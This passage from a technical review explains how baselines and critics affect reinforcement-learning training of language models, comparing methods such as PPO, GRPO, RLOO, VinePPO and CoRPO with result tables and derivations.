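In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on short chat replies with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. They argued that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens, so its gradients are less noisy than those of a robot controller learning from scratch, and reducing the noise further is not worth the added bias.

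They also compared whole methods on summaries and chat. GPT-4 judged how often each model's output beat a reference text.

| Method | Source of the baseline | Summaries | Chat, Pythia model | Chat, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic, with bootstrapping | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient, $\lambda=1$ | Critic | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | Running average of all rewards | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
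| RLOO, two responses | The other response | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four responses | The other three responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

A single running average did slightly better than a critic that predicted a different value at every token. The comparison between PPO and the $\lambda=1$ version is less clear because the $\lambda=1$ version also drops PPO's clip, although removing the clip alone made little difference. PPO's Llama model wrote replies averaging only 16.5 tokens, against 39.1 for the $\lambda=1$ version, so its very low win rate may be partly due to another problem with the run.

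### How accurate are critics on reasoning tasks?

A critic can be good at recognising hard problems and still be poor at judging individual steps. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition maths with PPO. To check the critic, they sampled 256 continuations from each intermediate step and treated the fraction that reached the right answer as the step's true value. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of that value started low and rose to about 65% during training.

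They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic predicted the highest value for the best one. For most of training, it did so about as often as random guessing would.

The usual diagnostic, *explained variance*, did not reveal this problem. It measures the share of the variation in rewards that the critic's predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks tested. A critic can reach a high value by predicting low rewards on hard problems and high rewards on easy ones, which is most of what a baseline needs. But bootstrapping depends on *changes* in the prediction within a single solution, and these are harder to learn because most steps barely affect the chance of success.

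*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the critic's predictions at fixed points along each response with the chance of success estimated from sampled continuations. The critic got the direction of change right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one solution, the model wrongly concluded that $x=0$ was the only answer. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

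They argue that such errors give tokens the wrong relative credit, since at $\lambda=1$ the difference between neighbouring advantages, $A_t-A_{t+1}$, equals $V_{t+1}-V_t$. The misplaced credit averages out over many samples at $\lambda=1$, but it may not at lower $\lambda$.

### Does a better critic produce a better model?

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with sampling. At each reasoning step, their method, VinePPO, generates nine continuations and uses their average reward as the value. These estimates are noisy but correct on average, so using the difference between successive values doesn't bias the gradient. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on competition problems and school maths, with both models they trained.

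The extra sampling made each update take up to twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took on the larger model and about a third on the smaller. These experiments show that better value estimates can help PPO, but VinePPO improves both the baseline and the estimate of later rewards, so they don't show which improvement mattered.

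Wang and colleagues kept the critic and changed the form of its output. With right-or-wrong rewards, the true value is a probability of success, and Bayes' rule gives the effect of each new token $a_t$:

$$\operatorname{logit} V_{t+1}-\operatorname{logit} V_t = \log\frac{\Pr(a_t\mid \text{success})}{\Pr(a_t\mid\text{failure})}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} V = \log\frac{V}{1-V},$$

with both probabilities conditional on the prompt and the tokens so far. Their critic therefore outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and applies a sigmoid to the total. It trains on the same final rewards as an ordinary critic.

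With the policy held fixed, this change raised the accuracy of the predicted direction from 50.7% to 52.7%, and from 51.1% to 53.9% on the clearer changes. PPO with the new critic beat standard PPO on maths by 7.0 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 8.4 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. These improvements are surprisingly large for such a small gain in directional accuracy. The new critic may also help in other ways, such as by keeping every prediction between 0 and 1.

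A more accurate critic doesn't always improve the policy. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) gave a critic the reference answer and a worked solution, neither of which the policy received. This leaves the average gradient unchanged at $\lambda=1$, because the extra information does not depend on the token the policy is about to choose. At the last token, this critic explained 97% of the variance in rewards, against 53% for an ordinary critic. Yet the policies trained with the two critics scored within 0.3 points of each other on average across five maths benchmarks. The critics were almost equally accurate near the start of a response, so most of the gain in accuracy came after the policy had made its early choices.

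### When does a critic beat a group mean?

Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO at many batch sizes in their main experiments. They expected bootstrapping to help at small batch sizes, where noise is the main problem, and to hurt at large ones, where averaging removes most of the noise but not the bias.

Their theory concerns the gradient's direction, since optimisers such as Adam largely cancel its length. An estimator's *alignment* $c$ is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true one. A value of 1 means they point the same way. Its *noise scale* $\nu$ is the variance from one response divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately

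$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Suppose PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=500$, and GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=2{,}000$. With 128 responses, PPO's expected cosine is 0.36 and GRPO's is 0.25. With 16,384 responses they are 0.79 and 0.94. With $q=(c_{\text{PPO}}/c_{\text{GRPO}})^2$, the two methods are equal at

$$B^* = \frac{q\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}}-\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1-q},$$

which is about 2,200 here. If the alignments are the same and PPO has less noise, GRPO gets closer as the batch grows but never overtakes it.

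They tested the theory in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same policy loss, which replaces PPO's usual clip with a mask on extreme probability ratios. The critic learned from final rewards, a practice known from an earlier method, VC-PPO. For the policy's advantages they followed another earlier method, VAPO, which raises $\lambda$ with the response length $H$:

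$$\lambda = 1-\frac{1}{\alpha H}.$$

For long responses, the actual reward then has a weight of at least about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at every token. This minimum is 0.00005 at $\alpha=0.1$, 0.14 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.51 at $\alpha=1.5$, so a smaller $\alpha$ means more bootstrapping.

The language-model runs used a 3-billion-parameter model trained on maths, with three seeds per setting, and a 4-billion-parameter model trained on computer tasks in a terminal, with one seed. The maths scores are averages over five benchmarks, and the terminal scores are averages over two.

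| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Maths | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not run | 33.8 | 32.0 |
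| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not run | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not run | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO outperformed GRPO with small batches in both the maths and terminal tasks. In maths, with batches of 1,024 responses, GRPO outperformed the most heavily bootstrapped version of PPO and matched the others. In the terminal tasks, where an attempt could run to 64 turns, GRPO matched PPO only with batches of 2,048.

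Two simulated control problems, Pendulum and the harder HalfCheetah, allowed finer comparisons. Wei and colleagues counted a method as ahead only if its lead exceeded two standard errors. "Level from" in the table means that PPO no longer led at that batch size or any larger one, and that the two methods tied at the largest size tested.

| Task | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
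|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO ahead from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | Level from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
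| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
| Maths | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Terminal | not run | Level from 2,048 | Level from 2,048 |

GRPO generally caught up later on longer tasks. One reason is that the gradient sums a score for every action, so the upper bound on its variance grows in proportion to the number of actions. Wei and colleagues also measured gradients in the control problems, using about two million simulated attempts to approximate the true gradient. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. Every PPO version was less aligned with the true gradient than GRPO was, but PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons.

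In the control problems, PPO with $\lambda=1$ scored within 0.004 of the $\alpha=1.5$ version at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost all the benefit of the lightly bootstrapped critic in these problems can therefore come from using it as a baseline. Unlike a group mean, a baseline that changes from step to step can depend on what has already happened in an attempt.

The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the baseline. PPO sampled one response per prompt and GRPO up to 16, so PPO's batches covered more prompts. The main language-model runs also gave the critic hidden information, such as reference solutions in maths, although this hardly affected accuracy in the separate maths test.

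Whether a critic is worth using also depends on the budget. In the terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ scored 33.8 using 128 attempts per update and an estimated 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed 512 attempts and an estimated 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9. These estimates exclude about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched both PPO versions with 18–29% less compute.

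### Reading the baseline from the policy itself

Much of a critic's computational overhead comes from training a second large model. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a linear regression on the policy's own hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The method, POISE, predicts the expected reward for a prompt. Its inputs are the hidden states, averaged over the last few tokens of the prompt and of the reasoning, and three measures of how uncertain the model was about its tokens.

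A response's hidden states may indicate whether it is right, so using them to compute its own baseline would break the independence condition. POISE therefore samples two responses per prompt and computes each one's baseline from the other's hidden states. In a maths-only test, this design averaged 50.1% across seven competitions. Computing the baseline from the same response cut the average to 40.7%, probably because the baseline then tends to be higher for right answers and cancels part of their advantage. That version also sampled only one response per prompt, but a valid baseline computed from the prompt alone still scored 47.5% with one response.

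The main experiments covered six domains, including maths, code and logic, and every method used the same number of responses per update. The scores are averages over 17 benchmarks.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 2 | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.75 | 47.96 |
| PPO, $\lambda=1$ | 1 | 57.24 | 49.33 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.10 | 49.92 |

The comparison with RLOO is the cleanest because only the baseline differs. RLOO uses the other response's reward, which is always 0 or 1, while POISE uses a prediction that can be anywhere between 0 and 1. That change raised the score by about 1.6 points on each model. POISE's lead over PPO is smaller, and PPO scored higher in some domains. Since PPO ran at $\lambda=1$, its critic also served only as a baseline.

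Choi and colleagues also found that the regression predicted rewards more accurately than a separately trained critic in most of 20 tests. But that critic read only the prompt, while the regression also used information from a response.

### A baseline with an exact formula

In *on-policy distillation*, a student model learns from a stronger teacher by generating text and comparing the two models' probabilities for each token. The usual baseline, the expected reward, has an exact formula for this loss, so the method needs no learned critic. The reward $r_t$ for token $y_t$ after the context $c_t$ is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher, $\pi_T$, gives that token, minus the logarithm of the student's probability. The training software detaches this reward and credits each token with its own reward only, ignoring those that follow. The expected reward at a position is therefore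 an average over possible next tokens, which Oh, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KL for a KL*, show is exactly the negative KL divergence between the student and the teacher:

$$V(c_t) = \mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_\theta}[r_t] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid c_t)\big).$$

Suppose the student gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The rewards are 0.59 and −1.61, and the baseline is −0.51. Subtracting the baseline gives advantages of +1.10 and −1.10. Without it, the second token produces a much larger update than the first, although the student samples both equally often.

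Oh and colleagues tested the exact baseline and an approximation that uses only the student's 20 most likely tokens. They also tested two existing methods that sum the *loss* over many tokens instead of sampling one. The table gives average scores on maths benchmarks for three students.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled token, no baseline | 29.8 | 42.9 | 29.9 |
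| One sampled token, exact baseline | 33.1 | 45.4 | 32.9 |
| One sampled token, 20-token baseline | 33.0 | 45.3 | 33.1 |
| Loss over 20 tokens | 30.2 | 42.8 | 29.5 |
| Loss over the whole vocabulary | 33.0 | 45.1 | 31.8 |

The 20-token approximation worked well as a detached baseline but brought little or no benefit as the loss. Leaving tokens out of the loss changes what the student learns to imitate, but leaving them out of the baseline affects only the variance, because the approximation does not depend on which token the student samples. Summing the loss over the whole vocabulary removes the noise from token sampling, so no baseline is needed, but each update took more than twice as long as with the baseline for the 4-billion-parameter student.

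On the smallest of these students, the baselines cut the estimated gradient variance by 45–74%. A rough baseline was enough, as the earlier parabola suggests. If the estimated KL divergence is off by 10%, the baseline keeps about 99% of the variance reduction. Using just five tokens gave nearly the same accuracy as using the exact value. The 20-token version had slightly lower variance than the exact one, which is possible because using the expected reward as the baseline does not always minimise the variance.

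## What happens when the baseline is moved on purpose in language-model training?

Raising the baseline makes training rely more on penalising wrong answers, and lowering it makes training rely more on reinforcing right ones. In language-model experiments, training on right answers alone narrows the range of outputs, so the model solves fewer problems when given many attempts. Penalising wrong answers more heavily keeps the model's token probabilities more spread out, which helps only sometimes. Few experiments move only the baseline, so most of these results also reflect changes in step size, prompt weighting or the choice of training data.

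### An upward push and a downward push

With rewards of 0 and 1, a right answer has an advantage of $1-b$ and a wrong one has $-b$. If the solve rate is $p$, the average update is

$$(1-b)\,p\,\bar s_+ \;-\; b\,(1-p)\,\bar s_-,$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are now the average scores of all possible right and wrong answers. Scores average to zero, so $p\,\bar s_+$ and $-(1-p)\,\bar s_-$ are equal, and both are the true gradient $\nabla p$. The update is therefore $(1-b)\nabla p + b\nabla p = \nabla p$. The baseline is exactly the share of the average gradient that comes from penalising wrong answers.

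The total weight is $(1-b)p$ for the upward push and $b(1-p)$ for the downward push. The table gives these weights for a prompt with a solve rate of 0.3.

| Baseline | Equivalent training rule, apart from step size | Upward push | Downward push | Sum of advantages per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right answers only | 0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| 0.3 | Subtract the expected reward | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
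| 0.5 | Rewards of +1 and −1, no baseline | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.20 |
| 0.91 | Rewards of +0.1 and −1, no baseline | 0.03 | 0.64 | −0.61 |
| 1 | Wrong answers only | 0 | 0.70 | −0.70 |

### Training on right or wrong answers alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared both ends of this range. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems, sampling eight answers to each. One run trained on only the right answers and another on only the wrong ones. A third method, W-REINFORCE, used rewards of +0.1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. They measured pass@$k$, the share of problems the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

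| Training | Baseline on the 0/1 scale | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 0 | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | Group mean | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| W-REINFORCE | 0.91 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| Wrong answers only | 1 | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

Training only on wrong answers, by penalizing them, raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO did. Training only on right answers gave a similar gain but cut pass@256 to well below the starting model's level. The AIME results show a similar pattern, although that test is small. Entropy stayed close to its starting level in the wrong-answer run and fell quickly in the right-answer run, with PPO and GRPO in between.

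Zhu and colleagues explain the difference through the *logits*, the numbers that the model converts into token probabilities. Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the model samples the first. Reinforcing it changes the three logits in proportion to +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, which suppresses the alternatives even if they also lead to right answers. A penalty reverses the signs, so it raises the logit of the more probable alternative most. Penalties also have little effect on a token the model was almost certain to choose, which protects ordinary grammar and phrasing.

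Comparing the two one-sided runs comes close to isolating the effect of the baseline's value, since baselines of 0 and 1 give the same average gradient. But each run discarded part of every batch, so the number of answers used in each update varied with the solve rate. The comparison with GRPO isolates the effect less well, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation and ignores groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, which the one-sided methods can learn from.

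*AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this comparison with the same model and training problems. W-REINFORCE and GRPO were again nearly equal on MATH at one attempt, at 76.3% and 76.2%. At 256 attempts, W-REINFORCE scored 96.6% on MATH and GRPO 94.7%. On a set of olympiad problems, they scored 75.1% and 72.0%, and on AIME 2024 they were level. Plain REINFORCE scored 74.1% on MATH at one attempt and 92.3% at 256, and its entropy fell almost to zero. The paper defines rewards as 0 and 1 in one place and as −1 and +1 in another. At every $k$, plain REINFORCE's MATH score is within 1.1 points of the score from Zhu and colleagues' run that trained only on right answers, which suggests that the REINFORCE run in *AGPO* used 0 and 1.

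Their own method, AGPO, starts from centred and rescaled advantages, then subtracts 1 from the advantage of every wrong answer. On MATH, it reached 77.2% with one attempt and 96.6% with 256. AGPO also changes the scaling and learns from groups in which every answer is wrong, so its lead over GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of having a baseline or of the baseline's value.

### Are all-wrong groups harmful?

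Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found a case where penalties were harmful. They tested rejection-based training, which samples several answers, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. Their version, RAFT++, adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. The "Reinforce" runs used rewards of +1 and −1, which amounts to a baseline of 0.5. The Reinforce-Rej runs used the same rewards but dropped every group whose answers were all right or all wrong. The scores are averages over three maths benchmarks.

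| Method | Baseline on the 0/1 scale | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT++ | 0 | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 0.5 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 0.5, mixed groups only | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | Group mean | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed as its entropy fell, and GRPO overtook it, which agrees with Zhu and colleagues. Very different starting solve rates may explain why Reinforce did poorly here while Zhu and colleagues succeeded with penalties alone. Their model already solved 63% of MATH problems at the first attempt, so a penalty could often move probability toward a right answer. On a prompt with a solve rate of 0.1, a baseline of 0.5 gives an upward push of 0.05 and a downward push of 0.45, and the model has few good alternatives to shift toward.

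To find out why GRPO beat Reinforce, Xiong and colleagues changed one component at a time on the Llama model. Dropping groups whose answers were all wrong raised the training reward substantially, while dropping groups whose answers were all right helped little. Dividing by the standard deviation after dropping both kinds also added little. They concluded that GRPO does better mainly because it ignores the all-wrong groups.

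Another run in the study casts doubt on this conclusion. It replaced the baseline of 0.5 with the group mean, which also gives every answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of zero, but the reward did not improve and the policy moved further from its starting point. This run is the study's closest test of the effect of the baseline's value alone.

Dropping all-wrong groups also changes how much weight each prompt gets. With four answers and a baseline of 0.5, it multiplies a prompt's average gradient by $1-(1-p)^3/2$, where $p$ is the solve rate. That is 0.64 at a solve rate of 0.1 and 0.94 at 0.5, so hard prompts lose influence. Subtracting the mean multiplies every prompt's average gradient by 0.75, whatever its solve rate. The benefit of dropping groups may therefore come partly from giving hard prompts less weight. Xiong and colleagues also tuned the batch size and learning rate separately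 for each method, which makes the final scores in the table harder to compare.

### Scaling the penalties instead of shifting the baseline

Decugis and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. They consider advantages of the form $c(p)(r-b)$, where $c$ sets how much each prompt counts and $b$ sets the balance between making good responses more likely and making bad ones less likely. For programming, they used Qwen 2.5 7B, which they first fine-tuned on worked solutions, and CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model. For software engineering, they used a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The training data could be up to 30 updates old for programming and 48 for software engineering, so the runs were only approximately on-policy.

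Adding a fixed amount to the group mean affects prompts unevenly. With a shift of 0.1, right answers get a negative advantage once the solve rate passes 0.9. Decugis and colleagues avoid this with AsymGRPO, which computes $r_i-\bar r$ as Dr. GRPO does and then divides the negative advantages by a constant $\delta$. On every prompt, the positive advantages then sum to $\delta$ times the magnitude of the negative ones. Setting $\delta=0.5$ doubles the negative advantages, and a very large $\delta$ shrinks them toward zero.

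This has the same effect as moving the baseline and rescaling the prompt's update:

$$A = \Big(1-p+\frac{p}{\delta}\Big)(r-b_\delta), \qquad b_\delta=\frac{p}{p+\delta(1-p)}.$$

| Solve rate | Baseline at $\delta=0.5$ | Gradient multiplied by | Baseline at $\delta=2$ | Gradient multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 1.30 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
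| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

Doubling the penalties thus multiplies the weight of a prompt with a solve rate of 0.9, relative to one with a solve rate of 0.1, by about 1.7. Adam can largely cancel an increase that all prompts share, but not this change in relative weight. The sweep over $\delta$ therefore mixes the effect of the baseline's value with the effect of giving easy prompts more weight.

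In the 7B runs, entropy collapsed when $\delta$ was above 1 and rose when it was below 1. Across the tested methods, final entropy followed the ratio of a right answer's advantage to the magnitude of a wrong answer's. In a related result, *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) shows theoretically that adjusting the advantages of right answers has the opposite local effect on entropy from adjusting those of wrong answers.

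Higher entropy did not make the solutions more diverse. The table gives results for the 7B model on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 454 programming problems. It also includes Power and FADE, two methods that change the prompt weights.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 42.3 | 52.2 |
| REINFORCE | 29.4 | 45.3 | 55.8 |
| Dr. GRPO ($\delta=1$) | 37.4 | 53.6 | 62.5 |
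| AsymGRPO ($\delta=0.5$) | 35.7 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Power ($\alpha=2$) | 40.3 | 56.6 | 66.0 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 58.0 | 68.2 |

Doubling the penalties lowered all three scores by about two points. On the 2024 AIME, which the model had not trained for, it raised pass@1 from 37.9% to 43.1% but lowered pass@100 from 81.4% to 79.2%, with uncertainties of several points. Because $\delta=0.5$ also favours easy prompts, the penalties may not be the cause of the weaker results at 100 attempts.

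REINFORCE did much worse than Dr. GRPO, but this may not show the effect of leaving the baseline out. Decugis and colleagues describe REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 in their analysis of the trained weights. If the benchmarked run used the same rewards, REINFORCE in effect had a fixed baseline of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 reward scale, while Dr. GRPO used a separate mean for each prompt.

### Why might penalties raise entropy?

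Changing $\delta$ does not alter the direction of a prompt's average gradient, so Decugis and colleagues attribute the entropy changes to the optimiser. They argue that each positive advantage lowers the logits of tokens the model never samples in a batch, and each negative one raises them. If the advantages sum to zero, these effects roughly cancel.

If three of eight equal-length answers are right, Dr. GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375, and the eight advantages add up to zero. With $\delta=0.5$, each wrong answer gets −0.75 and the total is about −1.9, so the unsampled tokens rise. Under plain gradient descent, each of these tokens moves in proportion to its probability, so a very rare token barely moves. Adam rescales the step for each parameter separately, so a token with a probability of one in a billion can move about as far as one with a probability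 of one in a thousand. The 7B model's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, and raising nearly all of them flattens the distribution.

This weakens Zhu and colleagues' account of penalties. The gradient favours alternatives that already have high probability under the model, but Adam's steps don't necessarily keep the gradient's proportions.

The trained weights give the theory some support. In the 7B runs with heavier penalties, 88–97% of the total weight change was in the output layer, which produces the logits, compared with less than 10% for Dr. GRPO. Along the main direction of that change, over 99.9% of tokens moved the same way, including tokens for languages unrelated to the programming tasks. This doesn't show whether the logits rose or fell. The effect was weaker in the 32B model, where the output layer accounted for only 4% of the change, though that run also used milder penalties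 ($\delta=0.8$).

The proof covers a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of the current gradient. It predicts the direction of the entropy change but not its size. All the runs used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so they can't separate the optimiser's effect from the feedback between updates and samples that was decisive in the bandit experiments. Decugis and colleagues recommend starting with balanced pushes and adding heavier penalties only if entropy collapses.

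### Changing the weight of each prompt

The factor $c(p)$ changes how much the model learns from each prompt, but not the balance between the two pushes. In the Power method, Decugis and colleagues multiply the centred advantages by $(1-\bar r)^{\alpha-1}$. A prompt's total push is then proportional to $p(1-p)^\alpha$, which peaks at a solve rate of $1/(1+\alpha)$. The peak is at 1/2 for Dr. GRPO ($\alpha=1$) and at 1/3 for $\alpha=2$.

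Prompts near the peak improve fastest. If most prompts have solve rates below 1/2, Dr. GRPO improves the easier ones faster than the hardest. This limits pass@$k$ at large $k$, where only the hardest problems remain unsolved. In the paper's fits, the unsolved share falls roughly as $k^{-s}$. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks, the exponent $s$ was 0.39 before training, 0.34 after Dr. GRPO and 0.39 after Power with $\alpha=2$. Making ten times as many attempts cuts the unsolved share by 59% when $s$ is 0.39 and by 54% when it is 0.34.

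In the 7B programming runs, moving the peak from 1/2 to 1/3 raised pass@$k$ by about three points at every $k$ reported. Methods with peaks between 0.25 and 0.4 had the best pass@100. The baseline stayed at the group mean throughout, so pass@$k$ can change substantially without any change to the baseline. The gain did not carry over to the 32B model, which scored 0.8 points lower than with Dr. GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@100. On the 2024 AIME, its pass@1 was 41.2%, against 58.4% with Dr. GRPO.

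During training, FADE (Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy) moves the peak to the current average solve rate and increases the penalties when entropy falls below a target. FADE scored highest on LiveCodeBench v6 at both model sizes, with a pass@100 of 85.3% on the 32B model, compared with 83.7% for Dr. GRPO. In ablations on the 7B model, entropy collapsed without the adjustable penalties, and diversity fell without the adjustable peak. So heavier penalties can help as a temporary correction, even though a constant $\delta$ of 0.5 did not help on LiveCodeBench v6.

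The best prompt weighting also depends on the starting model. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a base model on arithmetic puzzles that it initially solved 2.5% of the time. Weights that favoured hard prompts raised final accuracy to about 80%, compared with 74% for GRPO and RLOO. These weights made no meaningful difference for models that had already learned to reason through fine-tuning. One of the successful weightings, $c=1/p$, also assigns an advantage of −1 to every answer in an all-wrong group, where GRPO assigns zero, so the improvement may come partly from these penalties.

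### Putting a floor under the baseline

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the group-mean baseline with the larger of that mean and a fixed threshold. They used a threshold of 0 to train Qwen3-8B to judge pairs of proposed solutions. The reward was 1 or 0.5 for preferring the right solution and −1 or −2 for failing to.

These graded rewards can lead GRPO to reinforce wrong answers. In one of the CoRPO paper's examples, a wrong judgement received a reward of −1 in a group whose mean was −1.125, so GRPO gave it an advantage of +0.125. CoRPO gave it an advantage of −1. In one early batch, 18% of GRPO's responses were failures with positive advantages. With rewards of 0 and 1, the group mean is never below zero, so a wrong answer can't get a positive advantage. A floor on the baseline would then only add penalties and shrink the credit for right answers on hard prompts.

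| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO, average accuracy | CoRPO, average accuracy | GRPO, pass@16 | CoRPO, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 67.1 | 65.5 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| Code | Maths | 60.2 | 61.7 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| Maths | Maths | 63.0 | 61.5 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Maths | Code | 47.0 | 47.2 | 83.4 | 83.9 |

CoRPO lowered average accuracy by about 1.5 points on the subject used for training. It raised accuracy by 1.5 points when a model trained on code was tested on maths, but the 0.2-point gain from training on maths and testing on code is too small to mean much.

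Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of the baseline's value. The floor hardly affects the average gradient, since a fixed baseline gives the full gradient and the mean of a group of eight gives 7/8 of it. But it makes updates larger in groups that perform badly, and it penalises groups in which every response failed, which GRPO would ignore if their rewards were equal. The floor replaced the mean for about 70% of responses early in training and about 20% by the end. Early on, positive advantages contributed 0.3 times as much to the loss as negative ones.

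### Replacing the mean with a median or quantile

When every reward is 0 or 1, the median is also 0 or 1, except in an exact tie. If three of eight answers are right, the median is 0, so right answers get an advantage of 1 and wrong ones get 0. If five are right, the median is 1, so right answers get 0 and wrong ones get −1. Decugis and colleagues point out that a median baseline therefore switches abruptly from training only on right answers to training only on wrong ones when the solve rate passes 1/2. Using a $K$-quantile instead moves the switch to a solve rate of $1-K$, which is 0.6 for $K=0.4$.

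*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) uses $K$ to control how much the model explores. It argues that a few high rewards can raise the mean enough to give otherwise competent responses a negative advantage. When rewards are 0 or 1, these responses are wrong answers to hard prompts, and using a quantile of 0 as the baseline removes their penalty.

*MC-GRPO* (2026) uses the median reward as the baseline in GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO. Its gains were largest with two answers per prompt, and its lead in training reward narrowed with four. But the median of two numbers is their mean, so the gain at two answers must depend on something besides the median of those two rewards, such as an extra sample.

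A median baseline also changes the prompt weights, because each answer's own reward can change the median. With eight answers, and the two middle rewards averaged when they differ, the average gradient is 73% of the true gradient at a solve rate of 0.5 and 99% at 0.1 or 0.9. The group mean scales every prompt equally, so prompts with solve rates near 0.5 count for relatively less under the median. Results for the median therefore reflect changes in both the baseline value and the prompt weighting.

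On hard prompts, the median lowers the baseline to zero and removes the penalties, while CoRPO's floor raises the baseline and adds more penalties. Both methods can improve on GRPO in their own tests, but those tests used different tasks and reward scales, and no experiment has compared the two on the same model.

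## Why does the baseline change the objective when the data come from another policy?

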